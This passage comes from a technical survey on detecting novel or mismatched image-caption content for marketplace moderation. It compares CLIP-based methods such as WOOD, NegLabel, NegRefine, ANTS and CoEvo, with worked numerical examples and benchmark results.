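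The researchers trained six captioning models on COCO, the set of captioned photographs also used to train ZOC's text generator, and tested them on eight sets of unfamiliar images. With all eight sets combined, the two best models reached an AUROC of 90%, against 73% for the maximum softmax probability of an ordinary classifier. But some sets were easy. The best model scored 98.5% on random noise and only 76.9% on photographs of objects that don't appear in COCO, which are closer to what a marketplace needs to catch. On close-ups of such objects, a later version of ODIN did slightly better than the best captioning model listed (78.6% against 78.1%), although the researchers state that captioning models did best on every set.

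AUROC also depends on how the software chooses the caption's words. One model scored 73.6% on the new objects when the software searched for the most probable caption overall, but 55.5%, not much better than guessing, when it picked each word at random from the ten most likely.

### Unfamiliar pairs and mismatched pairs

In *A General-Purpose Multi-Modal OOD Detection Framework*, Duong, Wu and colleagues (2024) built a detector called WOOD that takes both an image and its text. It is meant to flag a familiar image with the wrong text, a matching image-text pair from a new source, and a familiar pair whose image has blurred patches.

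WOOD has two parts. One is a version of CLIP with further training, which measures the cosine similarity S between image and text and converts it into a probability:

P_match = 1 / (1 + exp(−S / 0.1))

The other is a classifier that takes the features of image and text together and estimates the probability, P_familiar, that the pair is ID. The novelty score is

1 − P_familiar × P_match

so a pair passes as familiar only if both probabilities are high. Three listings with invented values show how this works.

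| Listing | P_familiar | S | P_match | Novelty score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph of a bicycle, "red bicycle" | 0.96 | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.09 |
| Photograph of a bicycle, "velvet sofa" | 0.96 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Photograph of a tin of pouches, "tin of nicotine pouches" | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.81 |

In the second listing, the image and the text are each familiar, and only the matching part detects a problem. MCM would accept this listing because the photograph clearly fits the label "bicycle". In the third, the text describes the image correctly, so the matching part doesn't flag it and the classifier has to detect the new product. *'No' Matters* (2024), which studied images paired with dialogues, found a similar split in real data. The similarities of unfamiliar pairs clustered around 0.25 when image and dialogue matched and around 0.15 when they didn't.

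Duong and colleagues tested each part of WOOD separately. The AUROC values below are for CUB-200, a collection of bird photographs with written descriptions. The pairs from a new source are bird photographs from COCO with their captions.

| Score | Swapped descriptions | New source | Blurred patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCM | 47.2% | 81.4% | 51.6% |
| Matching part alone | 90.8% | 86.9% | 51.2% |
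| Classifier alone | 49.3% | 97.6% | 88.7% |
| Both parts of WOOD | 91.7% | 99.1% | 96.7% |

MCM and the classifier do no better than guessing on swapped descriptions. The matching part does better on the new source than the pouch example suggests, probably because, unlike an ordinary CLIP model, it was trained on labelled pairs from that source, which lowered their similarities.

The same labelled pairs inflate the results for new sources. Duong and colleagues replaced 3% of the training data with examples of what the detector should flag, 1% for each kind, and in the bird test the new-source examples came from the same collection as the test pairs. A marketplace can't collect such examples for a product it has never seen, but it could create mismatches by swapping descriptions between its own listings, so the results for mismatches should carry over better.

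WOOD detects large mismatches better than small ones. At a 5% false-flag rate, it caught 98.9% of the swapped captions in COCO, where the categories are as different as people and cats. It caught 71.5% in the bird collection, where a wrong description may differ only in the colour of a wing, and 62.3% among chest X-rays. A bicycle described as a sofa resembles the COCO test, while a counterfeit handbag with the description of a genuine one is more like the bird test.

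### Real photographs with false captions

Fact-checkers have long dealt with real photographs posted with false captions, which researchers call out-of-context images. In *COSMOS*, Aneja, Bregler and Nießner (2021) presented what they describe as the first automatic method for detecting them. It takes one image and two captions from different sources, and finds the object in the image that best fits each caption. If the two objects overlap by more than half but the captions score below 0.5 for similarity in meaning, it flags the image as out of context. On 1,700 hand-labelled images, half of them out of context, it was right about 85% of the time.

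A new upload normally has only one caption, so a platform would have to find the second elsewhere. COSMOS also replaces names with general words such as "person" and "location" before it processes the captions, so two captions that differ only in who the photograph shows or where it was taken become identical.

In *Similarity over Factuality*, Papadopoulos, Koutlis and colleagues (2024) trained a small classifier on a single number, the CLIP similarity between an image and its caption. The classifier beat several far more elaborate systems on NewsCLIPpings, a collection of news photographs in which software created the false pairs by swapping images or captions, with an accuracy of 80.7%. On VERITE, which contains real cases that human annotators checked, its accuracy was 70.9%. Adding similarities to images and texts found on the web raised these figures to 90.0% and 80.5%.

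The VERITE figures cover only photographs paired with captions about something else. VERITE also has 338 photographs whose captions are closely related to the image but misstate a person, date or event. *MMMMM* (2026), a classification of the ways posts mislead, gives the example of a photograph of a crowd at a 2021 music festival, posted as evidence of a large turnout at a rally. The photograph does show a large crowd, so its similarity to the caption should be high.

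Even with the web evidence, Papadopoulos and colleagues' method flagged only 12.4% of these photographs, along with 10.1% of the truthful pairs. It told the two apart with 51.2% accuracy, about the same as chance. CLIP similarity between image and caption drops when the caption is about something else, but barely changes when only a detail is false. The median was 0.31 for truthful pairs, 0.29 for pairs with a false detail and 0.24 for captions about something else.

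### Results from 2025 and 2026

Newer systems rely more heavily on outside evidence. In *SAFE-MR*, Ni (2026) compared ten methods, including a new one that estimates separately whether a post is false and whether there is enough evidence to decide. The new method was the most accurate, with 91.5% on NewsCLIPpings and 77.4% on the whole of VERITE. The VERITE score is only 11.2 points above the 66.2% a program would get by labelling every pair false, since 662 of the 1,000 pairs are false. In Ni's test, the similarity method of Papadopoulos and colleagues scored 67.5%.

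Ni also varied the evidence for 600 posts from three benchmarks. The new method was right 84.6% of the time with intact evidence and 64.3% with none. Ni gives no margins of error, but a fall of this size is plausible, since many captions make claims that the image can't confirm. One of Ni's illustrations is an aerial photograph captioned as a flood in "City A" in 2025. The photograph does show a flood, so refuting the caption requires the record that Japan's mapping agency took the picture in Mabi in July 2018.

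Such records are often missing. *NewsRECON* (2026) reports that reverse image search found no web pages for 172 of 624 out-of-context images, or 28%. The share would probably be much higher on a marketplace, where sellers photograph their own goods and no earlier copy exists.

Without such a record, a system can prompt a multimodal language model, which accepts both images and text, to assess whether the image matches the headline. The instructions in *MERIT* (2025) allow three answers: the image shows the specific subject of the headline, related content that doesn't confirm the specifics, or something else. The crowd photograph belongs in the second group, but so do many honest posts, and a platform could not send them all to reviewers.

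Even when a flag is correct, the reviewer may still have to find the misleading words in the caption. *MiD-VLM* (2026) tries to mark those words and finds this difficult even when the model has classified the image-caption pair correctly. A model can also reach high accuracy without comparing the image to the caption. *NepOOC-M* (2026) introduces a Nepali-English benchmark and finds that the text alone often reveals the answer, largely because of how the benchmark was built.

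### The uploader writes the caption

A match between image and caption is evidence that a post is ordinary only if problem posts match less often, and there is little reason to expect this on a marketplace. Someone selling nicotine pouches wants buyers to find them, and an accurate title helps. A more careful seller could write "small round tin, unopened", which is also true, or "face cream", which fits a round tin fairly well. All three captions match the photograph to some extent, and choosing among them takes no technical knowledge.

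None of the tests above involved people who wrote captions to get past a detector. The VERITE captions with a false detail are the nearest substitute, because they had to seem plausible to readers. Suppose one post in ten has such a caption. Papadopoulos and colleagues' method accepts 87.6% of these posts and 89.9% of truthful ones, so the share with a false detail falls only from 10% of all posts to 9.8% of accepted ones. If the false captions were about something else entirely, the share would fall to 3.5%. A platform therefore learns almost nothing from a match when a false caption stays close to what the image shows.

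A mismatch is more informative, but it is also common in honest posts. A seller might caption a photo of a sofa "Must go by Friday", and some people caption their photos with jokes. The benchmarks mostly use captions that describe the picture, either taken from news or written for research, so false-flag rates on a marketplace could be considerably higher.

WOOD's classifier doesn't fully avoid the problem. It uses the text as well as the image, so a familiar-sounding caption might make a new product look more familiar. Duong and colleagues did not test this, but a platform that adopted such a detector should check how much the novelty score changes when only the caption changes.

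### Descriptions from the platform

A platform could ignore the seller's text and compare the image with its own descriptions. The seller would then have no influence over the words, but could still deliberately alter the image. MCM already works this way, so it can't detect swapped descriptions. In the bird test, at 5% false flags, it caught only 37.3% of the pairs from a new source. On chest X-rays from a new source, its AUROC was 50.9%. Duong and colleagues attribute this to a lack of medical images in CLIP's training, so a platform with specialised content should not assume that its own labels will work.

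Software could also write a new caption for each image. Results from Shalev and colleagues suggest that the caption's likelihood would be a modest guide to whether the image shows a new product, since the best AUROC on photographs of new objects was about 77%. A model trained without images of nicotine pouches might caption a photograph of them "a jar of cream" with high confidence.

Another option is to turn the caption into a picture. Moholdt, Khan and Dang-Nguyen (2023), in *Detecting Out-of-Context Image-Caption Pairs in News*, used image generators to illustrate both captions of each COSMOS test image and then compared the results. The best version was right 68.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers first had to remove names and many other words from the captions, because the generators' safety filters blocked subjects such as drugs and violence, which a moderation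 system would need to process.

Comparing the generated caption with the seller's own would catch a bicycle listed as a sofa, but it could flag the wrong seller of nicotine pouches. If the software captions a tin of pouches as "a jar of cream", the comparison flags the seller who honestly wrote "tin of nicotine pouches" but not the one who wrote "face cream".

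## Adding words for unexpected content, 2023 to 2026

A detector that scores images against only the expected labels has no better match for an unfamiliar image, which is how MCM can pass the tin of nicotine pouches as "cosmetics". *CLASP*, a study of medical images by Islam, Bhandary Panambur and colleagues (2026), also describes how such scores can overlook unknown content that closely resembles an expected category. Negative labels add other possible matches. If "snuffbox" is among them and fits the tin better than "cosmetics" does, the tin looks unfamiliar.

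Choosing the words is difficult, because Fort's "out" words worked well only when the operator already knew what content would appear. In 2023, Hualiang Wang and colleagues tried to teach CLIP negation instead. Their method, CLIPN, adds a second text encoder and trains it on extra data to handle phrases such as "not containing a bicycle". The training takes more than 24 hours, and researchers soon got better results from ordinary words without any training.

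### A dictionary of negative labels

NegLabel, which Xue Jiang and colleagues published in 2024, takes its negative labels from WordNet, a large database of English words. As Ansari, Wang and Xiong (2025) explain in *NegRefine*, NegLabel uses CLIP's text encoder to measure how similar each noun and adjective is to the expected labels, then keeps the least similar 15%, or about 10,000 words in the usual set-up. For the marketplace, it would probably drop "handlebar", which is close to "bicycle", and keep "glacier".

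When an image arrives, the software compares it with both sets of labels and applies softmax to all the similarities together. The score is the share of the weight that falls on the expected labels:

S(x) = Σ_i exp(s_i / τ) / (Σ_i exp(s_i / τ) + Σ_j exp(n_j / τ))

Here s_i is the image's similarity to expected label i, n_j is its similarity to negative label j, and the temperature τ is 0.01. A high S(x) means the content is familiar, so 1 − S(x) is a novelty score.

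Suppose the only expected label is "cosmetics", whose similarity to the tin is 0.24, and the negative labels are "snuffbox" at 0.27 and "coin" at 0.22. Dividing by the temperature, 0.01, gives 24, 27 and 22. Only the differences matter, so we can subtract 24 from each and take the exponentials of 0, 3 and −2, which are 1, 20.09 and 0.14. The expected label gets 1 / 21.22 of the weight, or 4.7%, so the novelty score is 95.3%. With only one expected label, MCM would have rated the tin 100% familiar. At a temperature of 1, the expected label would get 33.2% of the weight, close to an even split between the three labels, and the novelty score would be only 66.8%.

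Negative labels also separate the two images that MCM could not distinguish. Image A had similarities of 0.28, 0.20 and 0.19 to "bicycle", "sofa" and "wine bottle", and image B had 0.15, 0.07 and 0.06. If we add one negative label with a similarity of 0.20 to both images, A scores 99.97% and B scores 0.67%. The score now depends on how well an image fits the expected labels overall, because that fit is compared with its similarity to the negative label.

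With thousands of negative labels, however, weak matches add up. If an image matches its one expected label at 0.30 and each of 10,000 negative labels at 0.20, its score is only 68.8%, even though every negative label is a much weaker match. NegLabel therefore splits the negative labels randomly into groups, computes a score for each group and averages the scores. With 100 groups of 100 labels, the score in this example rises to 99.5%.

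Grouping also limits how much any one word can change the score. Suppose one of the 10,000 words fits the image at 0.35, better than the expected label. Without groups, the score would fall to 0.7%. With groups, only one of the 100 scores drops sharply, and the average falls from 99.5% to 98.6%. The system can flag the image only if its threshold is very close to 100% or if the image also matches words in many other groups.

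NegLabel raised the average detection rate at 5% false flags from 56.1% to 74.6% on the four image collections that Ming and colleagues used to test MCM, with the 1,000 ImageNet categories as familiar content. This result depends heavily on the dictionary. In *Debiased Negative Mining Improves Out-of-distribution Detection with Pre-trained Vision-Language Models*, Peng, Lu and colleagues (2026) replaced WordNet with a list of common English words. NegLabel's detection rate fell from 98.1% to 34.6% on photographs of plants, but changed by less than four percentage points on the two collections of scenes. This is probably because WordNet contains many plant names that a list of common words lacks. A marketplace would have a similar problem with products that are newer than its dictionary.

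The rule for choosing words can exclude the right word even when the dictionary contains it. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *ANTS* that keeping only words far from the expected labels leaves gaps around those labels, and near-OOD content falls into these gaps. "Snuff" might describe the pouches fairly well, but it may be too close to "cigarettes" to be kept.

### When negative labels fit familiar images

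CSP, a 2024 method by Mengyuan Chen, Junyu Gao and Changsheng Xu, extends NegLabel's vocabulary by combining adjectives with general nouns such as "area", "creature" and "item". A label like "pinnate-leaved item" can match things that have no name in the vocabulary, but it can also match familiar things. Ansari and colleagues show four photographs of expected ImageNet categories that CSP wrongly flagged as unfamiliar.

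| Photograph | Expected label and similarity | Negative label and similarity |
|---|---|---|
| A daisy | daisy, 0.319 | blue-eyed african daisy, 0.348 |
| A beach | beach, 0.275 | costa rica, 0.315 |
| A bee on a flower | bee, 0.302 | tickseed sunflower, 0.319 |
| A leaf-shaped necklace | necklace, 0.289 | pinnate-leaved item, 0.291 |

In the first case, the negative label is a subtype of the expected one. CLIP tends to give specific labels higher similarities than general ones, so the subtype gets the higher similarity even for an ordinary daisy. With just these two labels, the photograph would score 5.2%. A marketplace that expects "bicycle" could have the same problem if its negative labels included "mountain bike".

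The beach is not in Costa Rica. Ansari and colleagues suspect that CLIP's training data linked the country's name with pictures of beaches. In the last two photographs, both labels are correct, because the bee is on a flower and the necklace is shaped like a leaf. No choice of dictionary will prevent this entirely, because most pictures fit more than one description.

NegRefine, their repair, starts by cleaning the word list. It uses a language model to check whether each negative label is a proper noun or, if not, a subcategory of any of the ten expected labels most similar to it, and removes the label if either is true. With the ImageNet labels, this removed 1,749 proper nouns, about a fifth of the list, and 307 subcategories, including "tandoor" (a kind of stove) and "calendula" (which the model classed as a daisy). Ansari and colleagues used a language model because WordNet's hierarchy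 is unreliable for this purpose. For example, it puts "african daisy" on the same level as "daisy".

They argue that losing the proper nouns does no harm, because a general word such as "island" will catch whatever "tobago" would have caught. That is reasonable for places but may be less so for a marketplace, where a brand name is sometimes the best description of a new product.

For images that match labels from both sets, NegRefine tests whether the two labels describe the image better together. The software takes the five best expected labels and the five best negative labels and joins them into 25 phrases, such as "necklace and pinnate-leaved item". It then compares each phrase with the negative label alone:

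P(x) = max_{i,j} exp(s(x, "y_i and n_j") / τ) / (exp(s(x, "y_i and n_j") / τ) + exp(s(x, n_j) / τ))

In this formula, s(x, w) is the similarity between image x and text w, y_i is an expected label, and n_j is a negative label. For the necklace, the joint phrase has a similarity of 0.340 and the negative label alone has 0.291, which gives a value of 99.3%. If the expected label had nothing to do with the picture, adding it to the negative label should not raise the similarity much. The final score is S(x) + 2P(x).

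This correction can clear a flagged image only if its S is close to the threshold. In Ansari and colleagues' examples, the threshold is 0.91 for S alone and 2.85 for the combined score. P cannot exceed 1, so an image with S below 0.85 stays flagged no matter how well the joint phrase fits. The correction can also flag an image that passed on S alone. For one such unfamiliar image, the joint phrase raised the similarity by only 0.0158. That puts P at about 83% and the combined score at 2.66 or less, so the system flagged it.

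NegRefine had an average detection rate of 69.9%, compared with 65.5% for CSP, on four collections that Ansari and colleagues chose because they contain few mislabelled familiar images. The word filter and the joint phrases each produced more than half of that gain when used alone. With only ten expected categories, NegRefine did slightly worse than CSP, so a marketplace with a short list of categories might not benefit.

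### Two other corrections

Peng and colleagues leave the doubtful words in and correct the total instead. They treat the dictionary as a mixture: a share p of its words fit some expected label, and the rest are true negatives. The exponentials of the true negatives then have the average

(average over the dictionary − p × average over related words) / (1 − p)

If the dictionary average for an image is 10, the average for related words is 16 and p is 0.5, then the average for the true negatives is (10 − 0.5 × 16) / 0.5, or 4. Without the correction, the negative side of the score would be two and a half times its correct size.

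Nobody has marked which words are related to the expected labels, so the software imitates related words by adding a little random noise to the labels' vectors. The share of related words, p, is a guess. Peng and colleagues set it to 0.5 and report stable results over a wide range of values, but it seems unlikely that half of an English dictionary relates to six kinds of second-hand goods. If p is too high, the formula subtracts too much and the average can turn negative.

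The correction raised NegLabel's average detection rate from 74.6% to 77.6%. Peng and colleagues call this a new state of the art, but their comparison leaves out CSP, for which Zhu and colleagues list 82.5% on the same collections. The correction might still be useful combined with other methods, since it needs no language model or extra images.

In *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trace the false matches to how NegLabel selects words. It compares text with text, but OpenAI trained CLIP to compare images with text. A word can be far from an expected label and still be close to photographs of that category. In one example, a picture of a triceratops matched "Amauropelta", a genus of ferns, better than "triceratops".

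The InterNeg method averages the vectors of some sample photographs from each expected category. It accepts a word only if, for every category, the word is less similar to the average than the category's own label is. If "bicycle" has a similarity of 0.30 to the average bicycle photograph, InterNeg rejects a word with a similarity of 0.31, however far that word is from "bicycle" as text. InterNeg involves no training, but unlike NegLabel it needs example images. An established marketplace could easily supply these for its existing categories, but staff would have to find photographs for a new one.

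### Asking a language model for the words

A language model can suggest categories that a dictionary lacks or that a distance rule would discard. EOE, a 2024 method by Chentao Cao and colleagues, gives a language model the names of the expected categories and asks what else might appear. MM-OOD, which Xu, Liu and colleagues present in *Vision Also You Need* (2026), adds pictures to the prompt and uses LLaVA, a multimodal language model.

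For near-OOD content, MM-OOD selects the most typical photograph of each expected category and prompts LLaVA to name other things that resemble it. For a bicycle, LLaVA might suggest "electric scooter". These suggestions stay too close to the picture to work for far-OOD content, so MM-OOD uses a language model to suggest something remote, an image generator to draw it, and LLaVA to produce a final label from the drawing.

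All of this happens before any upload arrives. CLIP still scores the uploads, and the language model never processes them. Running the language model on every upload would be slow. In tests by Zhu and colleagues, a multimodal model took 72.6 milliseconds to describe an image, 28 times as long as CLIP took to process one.

The published gains from MM-OOD are small. On four narrow lists of expected labels (birds, cars, dishes and pets), its detection rate averaged 98.6%, compared with 98.4% for taking the highest similarity to an expected label without using negative labels. Narrow lists are easy for almost any method, as they were in the tests of MCM, so these results are little evidence that the extra steps would help a general marketplace.

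### Negative labels from incoming images

Any list written in advance is a guess about what uploaders will post, and several detectors revise that guess as images arrive. They store words, descriptions or image vectors and use them to score later uploads, without retraining CLIP.

AdaNeg, published by Yabin Zhang and Lei Zhang in 2024, keeps NegLabel's words and adds a store of image vectors. Whenever an upload looks clearly unfamiliar, the software saves its CLIP vector and compares later uploads with it as well as with the words. Once the store holds vectors from a few tins of pouches, the next tin can match them even if no word in the dictionary describes it.

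ANTS, the method of Zhu and colleagues, turns the stored images into text. For each batch of uploads, the software runs these steps:

1. It scores the images seen so far with NegLabel and sets aside those above 0.9, which are probably familiar. From the rest, it picks the half with the lowest scores.
2. It prompts LLaVA to describe each selected image in fewer than eight words, without using the expected label that CLIP had assigned. The results run slightly over, at 8.4 words on average. One is "A boat on water under a cloudy sky." These sentences become negative labels.
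3. The software counts which expected labels CLIP has assigned most often to past images and takes the top 8%. For these, LLaVA suggests five names of things that look similar, such as "muffin" and "croissant".
4. It computes one score with the sentences and another with the similar-looking names, then combines them.

The sentences mainly help with far-OOD content and the names with near-OOD content. Limiting the names to a few expected labels is essential, because a name that resembles one expected category may describe another. When Zhu and colleagues requested names for all 1,000 ImageNet categories, the name-based score detected only 46.2% of far-OOD images. When they used only the top 8% of categories, it detected 76.6%. A marketplace with six categories would need a different cut-off, since 8% of six is less than one.

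To weight the two scores, the software calculates each score's average, a and b, on the images it selected in step 1. The weight of the sentence score is

λ = (1 − a) / ((1 − a) + (1 − b))

If the selected images average 0.1 on the sentence score and 0.4 on the other, λ is 0.9 / 1.5, or 0.6. The score that rates these images as less familiar gets more weight. This is sensible if the selected images are unfamiliar, but the formula cannot be used to verify that they are.

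ANTS learns only from images that NegLabel scores as somewhat unfamiliar. A tin that NegLabel scores at 0.95 never reaches LLaVA, so ANTS learns nothing from it. ANTS can also select familiar content by mistake. If it selects an odd photograph of face cream, LLaVA might describe it as "a small round pot with a lid", and that description would count against every other pot of cream. InterNeg also converts clearly unfamiliar uploads into new negative labels, in the form of text vectors, but it guards against this mistake by putting each one through the same comparison with the sample photographs that the dictionary words must pass.

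### Updating words and images together

Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-modal Proxy Evolving for OOD Detection with Vision-Language Models*, argue that AdaNeg adapts only half of the comparison, because its words never change. Their method, CoEvo, maintains four stores: expected labels, negative words, images judged familiar and images judged unfamiliar. Only the expected labels stay fixed. The image stores hold up to ten vectors for each label or word. Once a label or word has ten, a new image's vector replaces the least certain one if the new match is more certain.

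CoEvo first gives each upload a preliminary score, with a weight of 0.8 for the words and 0.2 for the images. It compares this score with a threshold that it adjusts to recent uploads. If the two are too close, it skips the update to its words and images. If the upload looks unfamiliar, CoEvo adds the five dictionary words that fit it best to the negative words. If it looks familiar, CoEvo adds the five that fit it worst, to cover more kinds of unfamiliar content. It also stores the image. Then it computes the final score with the weights reversed, 0.2 for the words and 0.8 for the images.

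The update therefore affects the upload that caused it. The tin that scored 4.7%, with "cosmetics" at 0.24, "snuffbox" at 0.27 and "coin" at 0.22, would see its word score drop to 0.6% if one of the five new words fit it at 0.29. New negative words can only lower this score, so the update tends to reinforce an initial judgment that an upload is unfamiliar. This helps if the judgment is right, but if the upload is really an unusual bicycle, the best-fitting words may include "velocipede", which would then lower the scores of other bicycles.

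Tang and colleagues measured how much each part contributed on the four usual collections. Updating only the words raised the average detection rate from 75.0% to 78.2%, updating only the images raised it to 82.6%, and updating both raised it to 89.8%. They advertise a 45.98% relative reduction in FPR95, the share of unfamiliar images missed, which fell 8.7 percentage points, from 18.9% with AdaNeg to 10.2% with CoEvo.

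### What updating costs

Two of the papers timed these detectors on the same model of graphics card. Tang and colleagues report speeds in images per second, converted here to milliseconds per image.

| Detector | Time measured by Zhu and colleagues | Time measured by Tang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| NegLabel | 2.61 ms | 1.04 ms |
| CSP | not tested | 1.03 ms |
| AdaNeg | 2.70 ms | 1.98 ms |
| ANTS | 2.84 ms | not tested |
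| CoEvo | not tested | 2.45 ms |

The time that updating adds differed between the two tests, with AdaNeg taking 3% longer than NegLabel in one and 91% longer in the other. This may be because Tang and colleagues processed images in batches of 128, which speeds up CLIP's part of the work and makes the updates a larger share of the total time. Even at CoEvo's speed, one card could process about 35 million images a day, so processing time is unlikely to stop a platform from using it.

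The average for ANTS is low because it rarely calls LLaVA. The published timings imply about one description for every 400 images, and a platform that receives a lot of unfamiliar content might need more. LLaVA also has to stay in the graphics card's memory, which Zhu and colleagues name as a limitation. Neither paper measures the extra work involved on a large platform, which would spread its uploads over many machines. Those machines would have to share what they store or each learn about new products separately.

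How much updating helps depends on how often unfamiliar content arrives. Tang and colleagues varied the mix of ImageNet pictures and unfamiliar scenes. With equal numbers of each, CoEvo's detection rate was 94.7%, against 78.5% for NegLabel. With 100 familiar images for every unfamiliar one, the rates were 85.2% and 80.3%, so the lead shrank from 16 percentage points to 5. The second test included only 100 unfamiliar images, so its figures are rough, but the smaller lead makes sense because a detector that learns from unfamiliar uploads learns less when there are few of them. The first tins of pouches on a marketplace would be similarly rare.

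Tang and colleagues also warn that their update rule may work poorly on noisy or adversarial uploads, so an uploader might be able to steer what the detector learns. Stored examples can also go out of date without any interference. If the marketplace starts allowing houseplants, adding "potted plant" to the expected labels is no longer enough, because the negative labels may include "cactus" and the image store may hold dozens of cactuses the system judged unfamiliar. These will count against every plant a seller uploads until someone removes them.

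## Which kinds of novel content are caught, 2023 to 2026

CoEvo's detection rate of 89.8% was measured on pictures of wildlife, scenes and textures, which look much less like the products a marketplace expects than a tin of nicotine pouches does. OpenOOD, a widely used benchmark, again uses the 1,000 ImageNet categories as familiar content. It tests unfamiliar collections in two groups, near-OOD for those that closely resemble the familiar content and far-OOD for those that resemble it less closely.

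### Similar and dissimilar content

Zhu and colleagues published OpenOOD results for ANTS and four other zero-shot detectors. Converted to detection rates at 5% false flags, they are:

| Detector | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
|---|---|---|
| MCM | 21.0% | 31.5% |
| EOE | 17.1% | 53.3% |
| NegLabel | 31.8% | 72.7% |
| AdaNeg | 32.5% | 82.7% |
| ANTS | 39.0% | 84.6% |

Even ANTS misses about three in five near-OOD images. Most of the progress since MCM has been on far-OOD images, where ANTS catches 53 percentage points more than MCM, compared with 18 points more on near-OOD images. Some of the gap between the two columns comes from the test's design, because OpenOOD grouped the collections by how well existing detectors did on them.

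EOE, which uses a language model to name things that might appear, catches fewer near-OOD images than MCM, although it ranks images better overall (AUROC of 66.9% against 60.1%). This is probably because it gives some familiar images very high novelty scores, which forces the threshold up. A name that fits an unfamiliar product can easily also fit an odd photograph of a familiar one.

Methods that learn from labelled examples remain competitive. A classifier that learned from deliberately altered copies of its training images, combined with a score that discards most of the classifier's internal signals, reached a near-OOD AUROC of 82.16%, compared with 82.15% for ANTS.

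Novel content is again much easier to catch when the list of expected categories is short. ANTS caught 98.0% on the near-OOD test with ten expected categories, compared with 95.0% for MCM. The imaginary marketplace has only six categories, but "furniture" covers many more kinds of object than a typical ImageNet category, so its results would probably fall between those of the two tests.

### What the collections contain

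Results differ widely between collections, which the averages don't show. The next table adds two methods, InterNeg and ClusterMine. InterNeg, by Xu and colleagues, checks negative labels against sample photographs. *ClusterMine* (Adaloglou, Asker and colleagues, 2025) doesn't use the names of the expected categories. It groups the familiar images by appearance and labels each group with the dictionary word that fits most of its images. The remaining words become negative labels.

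| Collection | Contents | AdaNeg | InterNeg | ANTS | ClusterMine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSB-hard | Categories close in meaning to ImageNet's | 25.1% | 30.0% | 37.3% | 31.5% |
| NINCO | Varied pictures, checked by hand for ImageNet content | 39.9% | 39.1% | 40.8% | 46.0% |
| OpenImage-O | Varied photographs, selected by hand | 70.2% | 67.7% | 71.1% | 69.3% |
| Textures | Surfaces and patterns | 78.6% | 81.8% | 83.5% | 32.3% |
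| iNaturalist | Plants | 99.3% | 99.6% | 99.2% | 82.0% |

InterNeg misses 0.40% of the plants and 69.96% of the SSB-hard images at the same false-flag rate. The miss rate depends much more on the image collection than on the detector, except for ClusterMine's poor result on textures. The many plant names in WordNet and the few plant categories in ImageNet both make the plants easier to catch.

Near-OOD images are harder to flag because an expected label and a negative label may describe them almost equally well. For one NINCO picture, ANTS gave the negative label "overshoes" a weight of 28% and the expected labels "slip-on shoe" and "clogs" 19% each. For another, it gave "quesadilla" 95% and the expected label "burrito" almost nothing. The second picture is easy to flag because LLaVA happened to suggest a name that fits. LLaVA is less likely to suggest a fitting name for a new product that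 has no established one.

Some apparent misses are faults in the test, like the mountain tent that a scene classifier labelled "campsite". Long, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, note that some benchmarks count "African bush elephant" as unfamiliar although "African elephant" is an expected category. They also mention a photograph labelled "athlete", an unfamiliar category, in which the athlete wears a T-shirt, an expected object. Ambiguous labels don't explain every miss, though, because NINCO is also difficult and people checked its images by hand.

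The opposite problem affects Places, one of the two scene collections in the usual test. Its creators removed scene categories that overlap with ImageNet, but a photograph of a kitchen can still show a familiar refrigerator. Adaloglou and colleagues cite an estimate that almost 60% of the collection contains content that overlaps with ImageNet. ANTS flags 79.8% of the collection. By that estimate, even if ANTS flags every image without familiar content, it must also flag about two-thirds of the images with familiar content. The benchmark counts all these flags as correct, but a marketplace that wants to detect new objects would consider many of them false alarms.

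### A larger CLIP model changes the ranking

These results come from small versions of CLIP. With a much larger version, ClusterMine's detection rate rose from 46.0% to 69.7% on NINCO and from 69.3% to 84.1% on OpenImage-O. Using a larger model may therefore help more with near-OOD content than switching between recent detectors.

With the larger model, MCM also overtook NegLabel. Its detection rate averaged 64.8%, against 57.8% for NegLabel, across six collections that Adaloglou and colleagues chose because they overlap little with ImageNet. NegLabel still did better on plants, with 97.5% against MCM's 83.9%.

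Model size is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Peng and colleagues tested both methods on a medium-sized CLIP model with the four usual collections, and NegLabel scored 75.2% to MCM's 55.8%. The six collections contain fewer of the plants and scenes that suit NegLabel. Adaloglou and colleagues also left out the grouping step that stops thousands of weak matches from adding up, because they saw no benefit from it. When they increased the number of negative labels from 10,000 to 40,000, NegLabel's average rose to 64.7%, almost level with MCM. As with ordinary classifiers, the best detector for one model may do poorly on another.

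### Content and style in ordinary classifiers

A detector can score highly on these benchmarks without recognising new content if the unfamiliar photographs differ from the familiar ones in lighting, framing or resolution, because it can respond to those differences instead. *ImageNet-OOD* (Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky, 2023) introduces a test for ordinary classifiers that keeps such differences small.

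They took their unfamiliar images from ImageNet-21K, the larger collection that contains the 1,000 ImageNet categories, so both sets were collected the same way. They removed categories that contain an expected category or fall within one, such as "frozen dessert", which includes ice cream. They also removed all living things, because the category hierarchy misses obvious links such as the one between herbivores and cattle. Finally, they spent 26 hours checking categories and images by hand, partly to remove pairs that people can't reliably tell apart, such as violas and violins. This left 31,807 images in 637 categories.

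On ImageNet-OOD, the advantage of newer scoring methods almost disappeared. The researchers tested nine methods on 13 classifiers. On OpenImage-O, the best newer method had an AUROC of 90.1%, compared with 84.6% for maximum softmax probability. On ImageNet-OOD, the same method scored 79.5%, slightly below the 79.8% of maximum softmax probability, and no method exceeded 80.7%. The newer methods probably score higher on OpenImage-O partly because they detect differences in how the photographs were taken and collected.

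Yang and colleagues then replaced the familiar photographs with sketches, cartoons and other renditions of the same categories. A detector that responds only to content should still give the new objects higher novelty scores. These are AUROC values for photographs of new objects against each kind of familiar image:

| Score | Familiar photographs | Familiar renditions | Familiar sketches |
|---|---|---|---|
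| Maximum softmax probability | 79.8% | 48.0% | 46.4% |
| Energy | 79.9% | 38.9% | 39.9% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 64.8% | 37.8% | 30.7% |
| ViM | 79.8% | 35.9% | 31.8% |

ViM is a newer method that combines the classifier's features with its outputs. Values below 50% mean that a drawing of a familiar object usually scores as more novel than a photograph of a new one. With the Mahalanobis distance, this happens in about 69% of pairs that include a sketch. On a platform, a drawing of a bicycle would tend to reach reviewers before a photograph of the first electric scooter.

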